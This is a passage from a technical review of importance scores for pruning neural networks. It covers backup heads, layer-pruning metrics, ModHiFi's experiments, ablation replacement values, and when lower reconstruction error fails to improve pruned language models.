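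The small loss measured when one head is removed is the right number for an engineer who keeps everything else, but it is misleading if the backup heads are also removed. In GPT-2 small, three heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

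Local reconstruction error avoids half of this problem. It measures what a head writes at its own layer, before later components can respond, so a main head keeps a high score even when ablating it barely changes the loss. When the two measures disagree, the local score is therefore not necessarily wrong. But a backup that writes little in the intact model gets a low local score, however important it would become if the main head were ablated. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component under any score that uses only the component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model.

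The proposed score measures how much a head's ablation effect increases after the main heads are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. The method requires two extra runs per candidate head, and the main heads must be identified first.

### Scores for whole layers

Removing a whole transformer block leaves the residual stream to carry the block's input straight to the next one. Block Influence, the score that ShortGPT uses to choose such blocks, compares the direction of the hidden state before and after block $i$. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, give it as

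$$\text{BI}_i=1-\mathbb E_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^\top X_{i+1,t}}{\|X_{i,t}\|_2\,\|X_{i+1,t}\|_2}\right]$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the hidden state that enters the block at token $t$. A block that hardly turns the hidden state scores near 0, and ShortGPT removes the blocks with the lowest scores.

Block Influence is nearly a local reconstruction error. If a block adds $f$ to a hidden state $X$, deleting the block causes a squared error of $\|f\|^2$. When $f$ is small and perpendicular to $X$, Block Influence is about $\|f\|^2/(2\|X\|^2)$, half the relative squared error. An addition of length 1 to a hidden state of length 10 scores about 0.005, and the same addition to a hidden state of length 100 scores about 0.00005. Block Influence therefore adjusts for the growth of hidden states with depth, but it does not measure any part of $f$ that points along $X$ or how the change affects later blocks.

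Dividing by the size of the hidden state seems to help. A blog post from January 2026, *The Perplexity Trap*, describes removing each of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn and comparing several scores with the rise in perplexity. The mean squared change in the hidden state, which is the plain local error from deleting the layer, had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with that rise in both models. Scores based on the angle did better. Cosine similarity, which gives the same kind of ranking as Block Influence, had a correlation of 0.58 for Mistral and 0.35 for Llama, though even 0.58 leaves many layers out of order.

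The same tests compared perplexity with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found rank correlations of 0.07 and −0.08. Removing layer 11 of Llama raised perplexity less than removing any other layer, but it reduced the share of problems solved from 48% to 22%. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of about 5 points. With only 32 layers per model, the tests could have missed a moderate correlation. Removing any one of the five layers whose removal raised Llama's perplexity least lowered accuracy by 17 to 28 points, and losses that large are harder to attribute to sampling error.

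Lu and colleagues tested whether such scores are worth computing. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, fine-tuned the rest, and compared several ways of choosing which layers to remove. The simplest was to remove layers from the end. In the table, the first number in each cell is average accuracy on eight tasks, and the second is the average without MMLU and CMMLU, broad exams in English and Chinese.

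| Model | Drop late layers | Lowest Block Influence | Least rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 49.1 / 51.9 | 39.3 / 44.2 | 45.5 / 51.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50.4 / 46.7 | 41.9 / 46.5 | 40.8 / 46.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 50.3 / 51.5 | 49.5 / 51.3 | 47.2 / 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 / 50.6 | 40.8 / 46.2 | 47.7 / 53.5 |

Dropping late layers beat Block Influence on the full average in all four models. Much of the gap comes from the two exams, where three of the four models pruned by Block Influence scored about 25%, close to chance. Without the exams, the two methods are level for Qwen and Gemma, and choosing layers by perplexity does best for Gemma and Llama. The comparison isn't quite fair to Block Influence, because its scores came from only ten short passages and fine-tuning can repair some choices of layers more easily than others. Still, the intuition that small changes don't matter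 isn't enough to justify Block Influence when dropping late layers does better on average.

Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026), in *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, criticize ShortGPT's similarity measure for ignoring how removing a block affects the rest of the model. They remove each block in turn, compare the final logits with the originals by cosine similarity, delete the block whose removal changes them least, and repeat. They compare only the highest logits because they regard the rest as mostly noise.

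They also found that some blocks had high SLEB importance scores even though removing them hardly affected perplexity. SLEB's score is a change in next-token loss, so the mismatch probably comes from the choice of calibration text or the way they normalized the scores, and it isn't evidence against local measures in particular.

Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, note that a change in the hidden state does not map simply onto a change in final performance. They attach a copy of the model's output layer to every block and measure how much each block changes the predicted probabilities, for example their uncertainty. This measure accounts for whether a change would alter a prediction made at that point, but not for how later blocks would respond to it.

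Hu's approach does measure that response, and it is computationally practical for whole blocks because a model with 32 blocks needs only 32 trial removals per step.

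## Tests of whether high-scoring components matter more

The direct way to test a local score is to remove some high-scoring components, then an equal number of low-scoring ones, and compare how much the network's predictions worsen. Kashyap and colleagues did this for ModHiFi's scores. They also added noise to components, pruned image classifiers and a language model, and made classifiers forget a class.

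The random search found small sets of components with a fidelity of around 0.8 in many layers, but it did not test whether high-scoring components matter more to the network's predictions. A set could reproduce its layer's output perfectly even if that layer had no effect on the predictions.

### Removing and disturbing high scorers

For the removal test, Kashyap and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which classifies 94.99% of images correctly. They deleted about 22% of the components, choosing high scorers, low scorers or a random set. In the noise tests, they added random Gaussian noise to the components' weights instead. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

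| Change | High scorers | Random set | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete about 22% of components | 70 | 32 | 1 |
| Noise of size 0.01 on 20% of high scorers or 80% of low scorers | 12 | not reported | 1 |
| Noise of size 0.02 on 50% of components | 85 | not reported | 1.4 |

A loss of 85 points leaves the network at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

The removal test is good evidence that the score carries information about predictions. The most useful result for pruning is that deleting low scorers was nearly harmless, while deleting the same number of components at random caused a 32-point drop. However, the test compares only the two ends of the ranking. A score that separated important components from unimportant ones but ordered each group randomly could produce the same contrast. Kashyap and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with contribution energy or weight size,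 so it doesn't show that their score does better than simpler ones.

The large numbers in the noise tests are weaker evidence than they appear. In a linear layer, noise of size $\sigma$ on a weight causes an expected local error of $\sigma^2$ times the energy of the activation that the weight multiplies. With $\sigma=0.01$, the expected error is 0.01 for an activation with energy 100 and 0.0001 for one with energy 1. High-scoring components probably tend to have large activations, so the same noise disturbs their layer's output more. The tests then show that larger local errors reduce accuracy more, but we would expect a similar contrast from any score that favors large activations.

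Noise also lowers the scores. As Kashyap and colleagues increased the noise from 0.005 to 0.05, the scores came to resemble those of an untrained network, where nearly all components score close to zero. They conclude that training produces high-fidelity components. This seems right, but the low scores don't mean that each component of an untrained network is unimportant to its layer. If 512 contributions don't overlap, their singleton scores must sum to 1, so the average score is about 0.002. Part of the rise in scores during training may therefore come from growing overlap between components.

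### Image classifiers after pruning

On ImageNet, Kashyap and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 to two sizes and compared the results with published methods, including ThiNet and DFPC, the earlier method that prunes without training data:

| Network | Accuracy | Reduction in computation | Speedup on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 1× | 1× |
| ModHiFi, light pruning | 76.70% | 2.17× | 1.70× |
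| DFPC, light pruning | 75.9% | 1.98× | 1.53× |
| ModHiFi, heavy pruning | 73.82% | 3.66× | 2.38× |
| DFPC, heavy pruning | 73.80% | 3.46× | 2.38× |
| ThiNet | 71.6% | 3.46× | 1.50× |

The paper's headline claim of an 11% speedup over the previous best matches the result at the light setting, where 1.70 is 11% more than 1.53. At the heavy setting, ModHiFi and DFPC are equally fast on a GPU and almost equally accurate.

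These networks are a weak test of the score because they had a lot of further training. Kashyap and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) after each round of pruning and for another 160 epochs at the end. The lightly pruned network ended up more accurate than the original, most likely because of the extra training, which the original didn't get.

Retraining can erase the difference between a good choice of components and a random one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B for the task of predicting Python code. They removed either the components with the lowest gradient-based scores or random ones, then trained the model further on Python. After a moderate amount of training, both versions performed equally well. But when Molchanov and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned a small ResNet on CIFAR-10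 for 70 epochs in total, random selection and selection by weight size still gave the worst results. A retrained network's accuracy can therefore reflect the score, but it is hard to tell how much.

The CIFAR experiments are more informative because they rely on compensation instead of retraining. On CIFAR-10, with computation cut about fourfold, ModHiFi's ResNet-50 had 91.02% accuracy, while a network pruned by deleting the channels with the smallest weights had 15.91%. Training the weight-pruned network on synthetic images for 100 epochs raised its accuracy to 90.12%. On CIFAR-100, with computation cut by a factor of 1.93, the weight-pruned network reached 73.83% after the same retraining, compared with 70.93% for ModHiFi.

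The gap between 91.02% and 15.91% isn't due to the score alone, because ModHiFi also applies compensation and updates the BatchNorm averages. Kashyap and colleagues tested these two corrections separately on CIFAR-10:

| BatchNorm update | Compensation | Accuracy | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.37% | 1.61× |
| No | Yes | 93.49% | 2.21× |
| Yes | No | 93.17% | 2.53× |
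| Yes | Yes | 93.76% | 3.22× |

Together, the corrections doubled the reduction in computation at about the same accuracy. The experiment lacked a control in which channels were selected by weight size, or at random, and then corrected in the same way. El Halabi and colleagues ran similar comparisons with other scores and found that refitting the weights mattered much more than which units they kept.

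Pruning without labels still requires good data. Kashyap and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 using three sets of synthetic images that differed in realism. The least realistic set gave 86.27% accuracy with computation cut by a factor of 2.63, and the most realistic gave 90.39% with computation cut by a factor of 3.50. Both the scores and the corrections use these images, so the test doesn't show whether poor images degrade the scores or the corrections more.

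### Llama-2-7B

The pruned Llama-2-7B models were not retrained, so retraining does not complicate the results, but ModHiFi's score here is the contribution-energy shortcut. Each cell gives perplexity on WikiText, then average accuracy on five tasks. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.12 and an accuracy of 69.00%.

| Method | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity | 30% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModHiFi, calibrated on WikiText | 5.97 / 64.23% | 7.91 / 57.16% | 11.53 / 48.63% |
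| ModHiFi, calibrated on Alpaca | 6.36 / 65.96% | 9.38 / 60.62% | 14.78 / 52.44% |
| SliceGPT | 6.46 / 59.96% | 8.13 / 51.39% | 10.96 / 45.82% |
| ShortGPT | not reported | 14.32 / 59.95% | 33.21 / 53.25% |

SliceGPT shrinks the vectors that pass between layers, ShortGPT deletes whole layers, and ModHiFi deletes neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, so the comparison is between kinds of pruning as much as between scores. The fairest comparison is between SliceGPT and ModHiFi when both are calibrated on WikiText. In that comparison, ModHiFi had higher task accuracy at every pruning level, and lower perplexity at 10% and 20% but not at 30%.

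At 20%, ModHiFi is more accurate than ShortGPT when calibrated on Alpaca but less accurate when calibrated on WikiText. At 30%, ShortGPT is the most accurate method, although its perplexity is about three times SliceGPT's.

Calibrating on Alpaca instead of WikiText made perplexity worse and task accuracy better at all three levels. At 20%, perplexity rose by 1.47 and accuracy by 3.46 points. This is plausibly because WikiText calibration favors components that are useful for text like that in the perplexity test, while Alpaca's questions and instructions are closer to the tasks. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports a similar problem in methods that remove whole layers. Across seven search algorithms, the rank correlation between perplexity and task accuracy was positive in all six settings when the search used one calibration objective, and negative in five of six when it used another.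 Seven algorithms are too few for precise estimates, but anyone who tests an importance score should report both perplexity and task accuracy.

### Forgetting a class

Class unlearning tests whether a score can find the components that matter for one kind of input. Kashyap and colleagues used ModHiFi to remove one CIFAR-10 class at a time and measured accuracy on that class and on the other nine. They compared the results with those of Jia and colleagues' earlier method, which needs retraining.

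| Network | Method | Forgotten class | Other classes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (originally 94.99%) | ModHiFi | 0.2% | 92.98% | 10 s |
| ResNet-50 | Jia and colleagues | 3.54% | 94.14% | 363 s |
| Swin-T (originally 92.31%) | ModHiFi | 8.83% | 73.57% | 2 s |
| Swin-T | Jia and colleagues | 1.20% | 90.69% | 235 s |

The 0.2% accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting, because lowering the network's final score for the class until the network never predicted it would give 0% without removing any knowledge of the class from earlier layers. The ResNet-50 result is more useful as a test of the component scores. Disabling the components that scored highest for one class nearly eliminated accuracy on that class but lowered accuracy on the others by only about two points, so the scores had identified components that were fairly specific to that class.

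The scores were less selective in other networks. In VGG-19, forgetting a class lowered accuracy on the others from 93.50% to 77.85%. In Swin-T, an image transformer, accuracy on the other classes fell by almost 19 points. One likely reason is that ModHiFi uses only images of the unwanted class, so a component that contributes strongly to every class also gets a high score.

The Swin-T test was also harsher because, for networks with LayerNorm and residual connections, Kashyap and colleagues reverse the sign of the selected weights instead of setting them to zero. This changes the layer's output twice as much as zeroing them would, so the local error is four times as large. Three epochs of fine-tuning on synthetic images of the other classes raised accuracy on those classes to 83.6% and lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.1%.

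### Correlation with measured ablation loss

A stricter test would be to ablate many components one at a time and check whether the ranking by score matches the ranking by damage. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Kashyap and colleagues write that fidelity "correlates strongly" with the effect of removing components, but they give no coefficient. The figure they cite shows the best fidelity that random sets reached, not the effect of removal, so the claim rests on the comparisons between groups.

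Molchanov and colleagues set a standard for such tests in 2019. They set each filter of a trained ImageNet classifier to zero in turn, measured the change in loss on a few thousand images, and compared these measurements with scores that take much less computation. The first number in each cell is the average Spearman correlation within a layer, and the second is the correlation across all layers:

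| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score, measured after BatchNorm | 0.870 / 0.965 | 0.974 / 0.999 | 0.849 / 0.932 |
| Weight size | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.603 / 0.812 | 0.737 / 0.300 |
| Older gradient score, based on layer outputs | 0.586 / 0.287 | 0.581 / 0.968 | 0.699 / 0.472 |

The table provides a baseline for judging local reconstruction error, although none of its scores measure it. A good gradient score reaches about 0.85 to 0.97 within a layer, and even weight size, which ignores the data, reaches 0.6 to 0.74. A local score should do clearly better than weight size to be worth computing.

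The correlation also depends on where the score is measured. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 for the first convolution in each block when they computed the gradient score after the BatchNorm step, and 0.275 when they computed it before. ModHiFi measures contributions before BatchNorm and adjusts only for their averages, so it would be worth running a similar check on ModHiFi.

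A high correlation also doesn't guarantee good pruning. Optimal Brain Damage had a correlation of 0.901 across all layers in the same ResNet-18, but performed poorly at pruning. Molchanov and colleagues squared its scores to compute the correlation, but the pruning procedure uses the signed scores, so it first removes the components whose estimated effect is most negative.

For language models, the closest test of a local score comes from Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. Their components are attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks and the input embedding, whose outputs add up in the residual stream. A later feed-forward block multiplies this sum by a weight matrix $W_{\text{up}}$, so a component with output $c_k$ contributes $c_kW_{\text{up}}$ to the result. The score is the length of that contribution, added up over all later feed-forward blocks:

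$$\text{score}_{k\to m}=\|c_k W_{\text{up}}\|_2$$

This score is close to the square root of contribution energy, but it measures the contribution in the layers that receive the component's output. A second score, for attention, uses the standard deviation of a component's contribution across the tokens that a head can attend to, because adding the same amount to every token's attention score doesn't change the attention weights.

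Chen and colleagues then subtracted each component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later feed-forward blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity. In Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, the within-layer rank correlation between a component's score and this rise was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for feed-forward blocks. It stayed between 0.72 and 0.96 across the Pythia models tested, which had 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These correlations are comparable to those of Molchanov's gradient score, and computing the reconstruction error needs no gradients.

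The result is encouraging for local scores, but the scores and perplexity changes both span four to five orders of magnitude, and components that differ a thousandfold are easier to rank than ones that differ by 10%. The test on Pythia-6.9B also covers only 156 ablations, or about five for each of its 32 layers. Pruning, by contrast, often requires choosing among thousands of neurons in one layer, many with similar scores.

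Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, studied those smaller components and found a serious failure. Each feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which they call channels. If channel $i$ has activation $u_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, its contribution energy over all outputs is $\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]\,\|v_i\|^2$. Their loss-based score replaces the length of $v_i$ with its alignment with the gradient $g$ of the loss:

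$$\mathrm{LP}_i=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^2\,(v_i^\top g)^2\big]$$

A channel that writes strongly in a direction perpendicular to the gradient has high contribution energy but a loss score of zero. In the median layer, 1% of the channels accounted for 58.7% of the total loss score. These "supernodes" overlapped only weakly with the 1% of channels that had the largest activations.

When Cherilyn and Safaai deleted half of the channels, deliberately including the supernodes, perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 800,000. At the same sparsity, a version of Wanda adapted to whole channels gave a perplexity of 989.2, compared with 54.8 for a method that used the loss score and protected every supernode. The existing methods they tested all removed between 20% and 42% of the supernodes. ModHiFi might do better because it adds compensation, but this experiment doesn't test it.

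Only about 6% of supernodes were common to the sets identified on two different kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and computer code. The channels with the largest activations were more stable, and protecting them instead of the supernodes also worked well when the rest of the pruning method stayed the same. A local measure can therefore help to prevent the worst deletions, even if it is a poor guide to which channels have the highest loss score.

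Multiplying a local score by an average sensitivity may work less well in larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of channels accounted for 40.2% of the total loss score under a matched procedure, and 38.3% when Cherilyn and Safaai averaged activations and gradients separately before multiplying them. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 61.4% and 32.1%. Large activations and large gradients seem to occur on the same tokens more often in the larger model, and this pattern is lost when they are averaged separately.

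Michaud and colleagues found that gradient scores in Llama-3.2-1B correlate only "moderately" with the measured effect of ablating neurons. The loss score in *Supernodes and Halos* is also a gradient-based estimate, so its low overlap with large activations is a disagreement between two approximations, and the perplexity after pruning is stronger evidence.

*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared nine compression settings and found that perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.97 with error in the layers' activations and −0.43 with error in their weights. This supports measuring error in a layer's output. But the study compared whole compressed models, so it doesn't show that such errors indicate how important each component within a model is.

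Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on six datasets. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not those with the most important components for the task. This is another case in which the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance, though the analogy is loose because a change made by fine-tuning isn't damage.

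### What takes the removed component's place

All these correlations depend on how researchers ablate a component, because the replacement value affects the damage. This is easiest to see with local error. Suppose two units each have an outgoing weight of 1. Unit A's activation is 9 or 11 with equal probability, and unit B's is 0 or 4. The local reconstruction errors are:

| Replacement for the activation | Unit A | Unit B |
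|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 8 |
| The unit's average | 1 | 4 |
| Its activation on a random input | 2 | 8 |

Unit A looks over twelve times as important as unit B when the replacement is zero, but unit B looks four times as important as unit A when the replacement is the average. Unit A makes a large contribution that hardly varies, so it acts mostly like a bias, a constant that the layer adds regardless of the input.

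Real models contain components like this. Chen and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small predicts which name completes a sentence, measuring each component's contribution by tracing the prediction back through the network. Components in the first layer had high contribution scores whether or not the prompt contained the task, but components known to perform the task scored much lower when the researchers removed it from the prompt.

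Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that the damage from a poor replacement combines two effects. One is deletion, the loss of the information the component carried. The other is "spoofing", in which the replacement gives later layers false or contradictory information. Suppose a component's output indicates that the next word should be "John". Replacing it with the component's output from another prompt removes that information, but may also give later layers the false information that the word should be "Tom".

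To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the original model's prediction, $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between them. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

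They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over its possible values, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful of those values, and the optimal constant does at most that much. The optimal constant also carries no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from using zero, the average activation or a random activation must come from spoofing.

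Li and Janson measured the difference on GPT-2 small, ablating attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the name-completion task. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names:

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
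|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with zero did nine times the necessary damage, and replacing it with its average did three times the necessary damage. Zero ablation can also rank components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, as their correlation of 0.590 shows. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, though, because its replacement still contains some information about the original prompt.

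The average is always the constant that minimizes local squared error, but it was often far from the best constant for the model's predictions, as we would expect from Asiaee's formula. Finding the best constant for the predictions requires repeated forward and backward passes through the rest of the model, which a local score avoids.

The right replacement depends on what the score is for. An engineer who deletes a neuron from a linear layer can easily add the neuron's average contribution to the layer's bias, so the damage from replacing the neuron with a good constant is more relevant than the damage from replacing it with zero. ModHiFi's scores for networks with BatchNorm fit this use because they subtract each contribution's average. Its scores for language models don't subtract the average, so a neuron like unit A would rank far above one like unit B.

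Compensation can recover more of a missing component's output than any constant can, because it uses the remaining components, whose outputs vary with the input. Li and Janson deliberately rule out such replacements because they want to measure how much the intact model relies on the information in a component. Two components that carry the same vital information can therefore both be important by their measure, even if each has a leave-one-out error of zero.

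## When a lower reconstruction error does not give a better model

After pruning a model, an engineer can adjust the remaining weights to reduce the reconstruction error further. Several groups tested whether this improves the model by driving the error as low as they could and then measuring perplexity and task accuracy. Most reductions improved the model, but some made it worse, so reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to performance.

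Lowering the reconstruction error may not improve the model, for at least three reasons. The adjusted weights may overfit, matching the original model on the calibration data but not on new text. Small errors in each layer may accumulate into a large one. Reconstruction error may also be the wrong objective, because errors of equal size can change the loss by different amounts, and a heavily pruned model may do better if it doesn't have to imitate the original's activations.

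### Reducing the error by about 90%

Shin, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, gave an early and clear demonstration of the problem. They removed half of the weights of LLaMA-7B, starting with ordinary layer-by-layer pruning, and then made three changes in turn:

1. Block-wise reconstruction adjusts all the remaining weights in a transformer block together, so that the block's output stays close to the original.
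2. Global propagation makes each block match the original model's activations from altered inputs, as in the channel pruning method of He and colleagues. Before this change, the target was what the original block would produce from the altered input.
3. Cross-block reconstruction adjusts two neighboring blocks together and then moves on by one block, so that consecutive pairs overlap.

They adjusted the weights by gradient descent on 256 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4. The table shows the results for weights chosen with Wanda. The error is the mean squared difference in the last block's output on the calibration passages. Perplexity is averaged over three datasets and accuracy over seven tasks.

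| Method | Error | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 3.56 | 9.77 | 54.24% |
| Block-wise reconstruction | 1.33 | 9.02 | 55.14% |
| With global propagation | 0.51 | 8.83 | 56.22% |
| With cross-block reconstruction | 0.38 | 9.18 | 55.94% |
| Unpruned model | 0 | 7.71 | 60.00% |

The first two changes cut the reconstruction error by 86% and improved both perplexity and accuracy, but they closed only 46% of the perplexity gap to the unpruned model. The third change cut the error by another quarter, but perplexity rose and accuracy fell slightly.

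Perplexity also rose at the last step when SparseGPT or weight size was used to choose which weights to remove. Together, the three changes reduced the error by 87–94%, depending on the pruning method. With SparseGPT, the version with the largest error had the highest accuracy, 55.49%, compared with 55.07% for the version with the smallest error.

### Overfitting to the calibration data

Error accumulating across blocks can't explain why the last step made the model worse, because Shin and colleagues measured the error after the last block, where it already includes the error from earlier blocks. They therefore compared the error on the calibration passages with the error on new text.

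With Wanda, cross-block reconstruction lowered the error on the calibration passages from 0.51 to 0.38 but raised it on new C4 text from 1.98 to 2.31. Even before this step, the error on new C4 text was about four times the calibration error. Having too few calibration passages was part of the problem, because those passages also came from C4 and a difference in the kind of text can't be the only cause.

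The much smaller OPT-125M did not overfit in this way. The last step reduced its error on both the calibration passages and new text, and its perplexity fell too. In all six combinations of model and pruning method, perplexity moved in the same direction as the error on new text. Reconstruction error was a useful guide to perplexity here, but only when measured on text the engineers had not used to adjust the weights.

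The number of adjustable weights probably explains the difference. After pruning, a block of LLaMA-7B has about 100 million weights left to adjust and a pair of blocks has about 200 million, while a block of OPT-125M has about 3.5 million. In both cases the calibration data contains only about 262,000 tokens.

As a remedy, Shin and colleagues propose letting the original model write more calibration text. They chose a first token at random, took the model's most probable token for the next four positions, and then sampled the rest from the model's predictions, up to 2,048 tokens. They produced 10,240 texts this way, discarding openings that weren't in English. Adding more of these texts generally lowered both the error on new text and the perplexity of LLaMA-7B. The method needs no outside data, but some of the texts were program code, which is poor calibration data for English tasks. The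 method also changes both the amount and the kind of text, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

### How much of the model to reconstruct at once

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, varied the size of the unit they reconstructed, from a single weight matrix to a quarter of the model. They used 1,024 passages of up to 4,096 tokens, which is up to 16 times as much text as in Shin's experiment. The table shows results for models pruned with Wanda in a 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four neighboring weights and which some GPUs can exploit. Each cell gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on seven tasks.

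| Unit reconstructed | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.85 / 45.67% | 8.39 / 53.23% | 8.00 / 66.41% |
| Half a block | 10.24 / 55.23% | 6.22 / 58.77% | 6.06 / 68.79% |
| One block | 10.31 / 54.44% | 6.29 / 58.65% | 5.97 / 69.06% |
| Two blocks | 10.32 / 52.72% | 6.35 / 57.84% | 6.01 / 69.19% |
| A quarter of the model | 10.53 / 52.87% | 6.32 / 57.11% | 6.13 / 69.05% |

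Half-block units, which separate the attention part from the feed-forward part, worked best for the two smaller models, and units of one or two blocks worked best for Qwen-2.5-32B. Wagner and colleagues conclude that quality hardly depends on the size of the unit, so engineers can choose whatever fits in memory. This is true of perplexity, but on LLaMA-3-8B accuracy was 2.5 points higher with half a block than with two, which could matter in practice. The results agree with Shin's finding that a larger unit is not necessarily better.

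Single matrices were the exception. In a separate comparison with 256 passages, fitting each matrix of LLaMA-2-13B separately gave a worse perplexity (7.59) than fitting whole blocks (6.22). On Qwen-2.5-72B, the two perplexities were almost equal (5.96 and 5.86). Fitting matrices separately did especially badly when it had to match the original model's activations from altered inputs.

When each matrix is reconstructed separately, it has to reproduce its own output before the next nonlinearity, so the measured error includes errors that the nonlinearity would remove. Reconstructing the whole feed-forward part as a unit leaves those errors out and means that one matrix can make up for errors in another. Subset fidelity and Wanda's importance score have the same problem as separate reconstruction, because both measure the error directly after one matrix.

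Reconstruction also made the choice of weights less important. In the next table, each cell gives perplexity on WikiText before and after reconstructing one block at a time, again with the 2:4 pattern:

| Model | Smallest weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 21,018 → 31.35 | 65.86 → 20.48 | 28.16 → 19.54 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.09 → 10.06 | 9.90 → 6.98 | 9.14 → 7.01 |
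| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,975 → 10.18 | 15.98 → 9.60 | 13.02 → 9.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 38.34 → 6.31 | 37.52 → 6.50 | 7.11 → 6.71 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.23 → 4.60 | 5.02 → 4.56 | 5.22 → 4.79 |

After reconstruction, removing the smallest weights was still the worst choice in the smaller models but became the best in Qwen-2.5-32B, even though it had given more than five times SparseGPT's perplexity beforehand. El Halabi and colleagues had also found that refitting image classifiers mattered more than which neurons they kept. Some importance scores may therefore look better partly because the pruned model needs less repair afterwards. But the language-model tests removed scattered weights, each with many possible substitutes nearby. The choice of what to remove could matter more for whole neurons or heads.

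### Correcting inherited errors

The experiments of Wagner and colleagues also isolate the effect of accumulation. They compared two targets with the same altered inputs, pruned weights and calibration data. One was the original block's response to the altered input, which leaves errors from earlier blocks uncorrected. The other was the original model's activation, as in global propagation, which lets each unit cancel some of the error it receives. These are the resulting perplexities of LLaMA-3-8B with the 2:4 pattern:

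| Unit reconstructed | Inherited errors left alone | Inherited errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Half a block | 15.79 | 9.96 |
| One block | 11.14 | 10.34 |
| Two blocks | 10.74 | 10.34 |
| Eight blocks | 10.44 | 10.57 |

Correcting the inherited errors made a large difference when the unit was half a block but almost none when it was eight blocks, probably because the later layers in such a large unit already learn to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The gap for half a block was smaller when the calibration text came from another collection, MiniPile (11.48 and 9.65).

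Wagner and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two targets across all their tests. With half the weights removed in an unstructured pattern and half a block as the unit, LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity was 7.99 with one target and 7.75 with the other. Accumulation therefore seems to matter most when the damage is large and the units are small, and a low error in every unit can then still add up to a poor model.

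### Matching several later layers

The method of Lucas and Mazumder, called SNOWS, is a compromise between a local objective and a global one. It adjusts one layer at a time to reduce the errors there and after the next $K$ operations:

$$\min_{\hat W_\ell}\ \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big\|Y_{\ell+k}-f_{\ell:\ell+k}(X_\ell,\hat W_\ell)\big\|^2$$

Here $X_\ell$ is the input to layer $\ell$, $\hat W_\ell$ are the layer's pruned weights, $f_{\ell:\ell+k}$ is the computation from that layer through the next $k$ operations, and $Y_{\ell+k}$ is the original network's result at the same point. With the largest possible $K$, the sum extends to the network's output.

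Least squares can't solve this problem, because nonlinear functions lie between the weights and the later errors. SNOWS instead uses Newton's method, which approximates the objective by a quadratic function and moves to its minimum. The Hessian of that function can be 4.2 million by 4.2 million, too large to store. SNOWS therefore computes only the Hessian's product with one vector at a time, which is enough to find the step by the conjugate gradient method.

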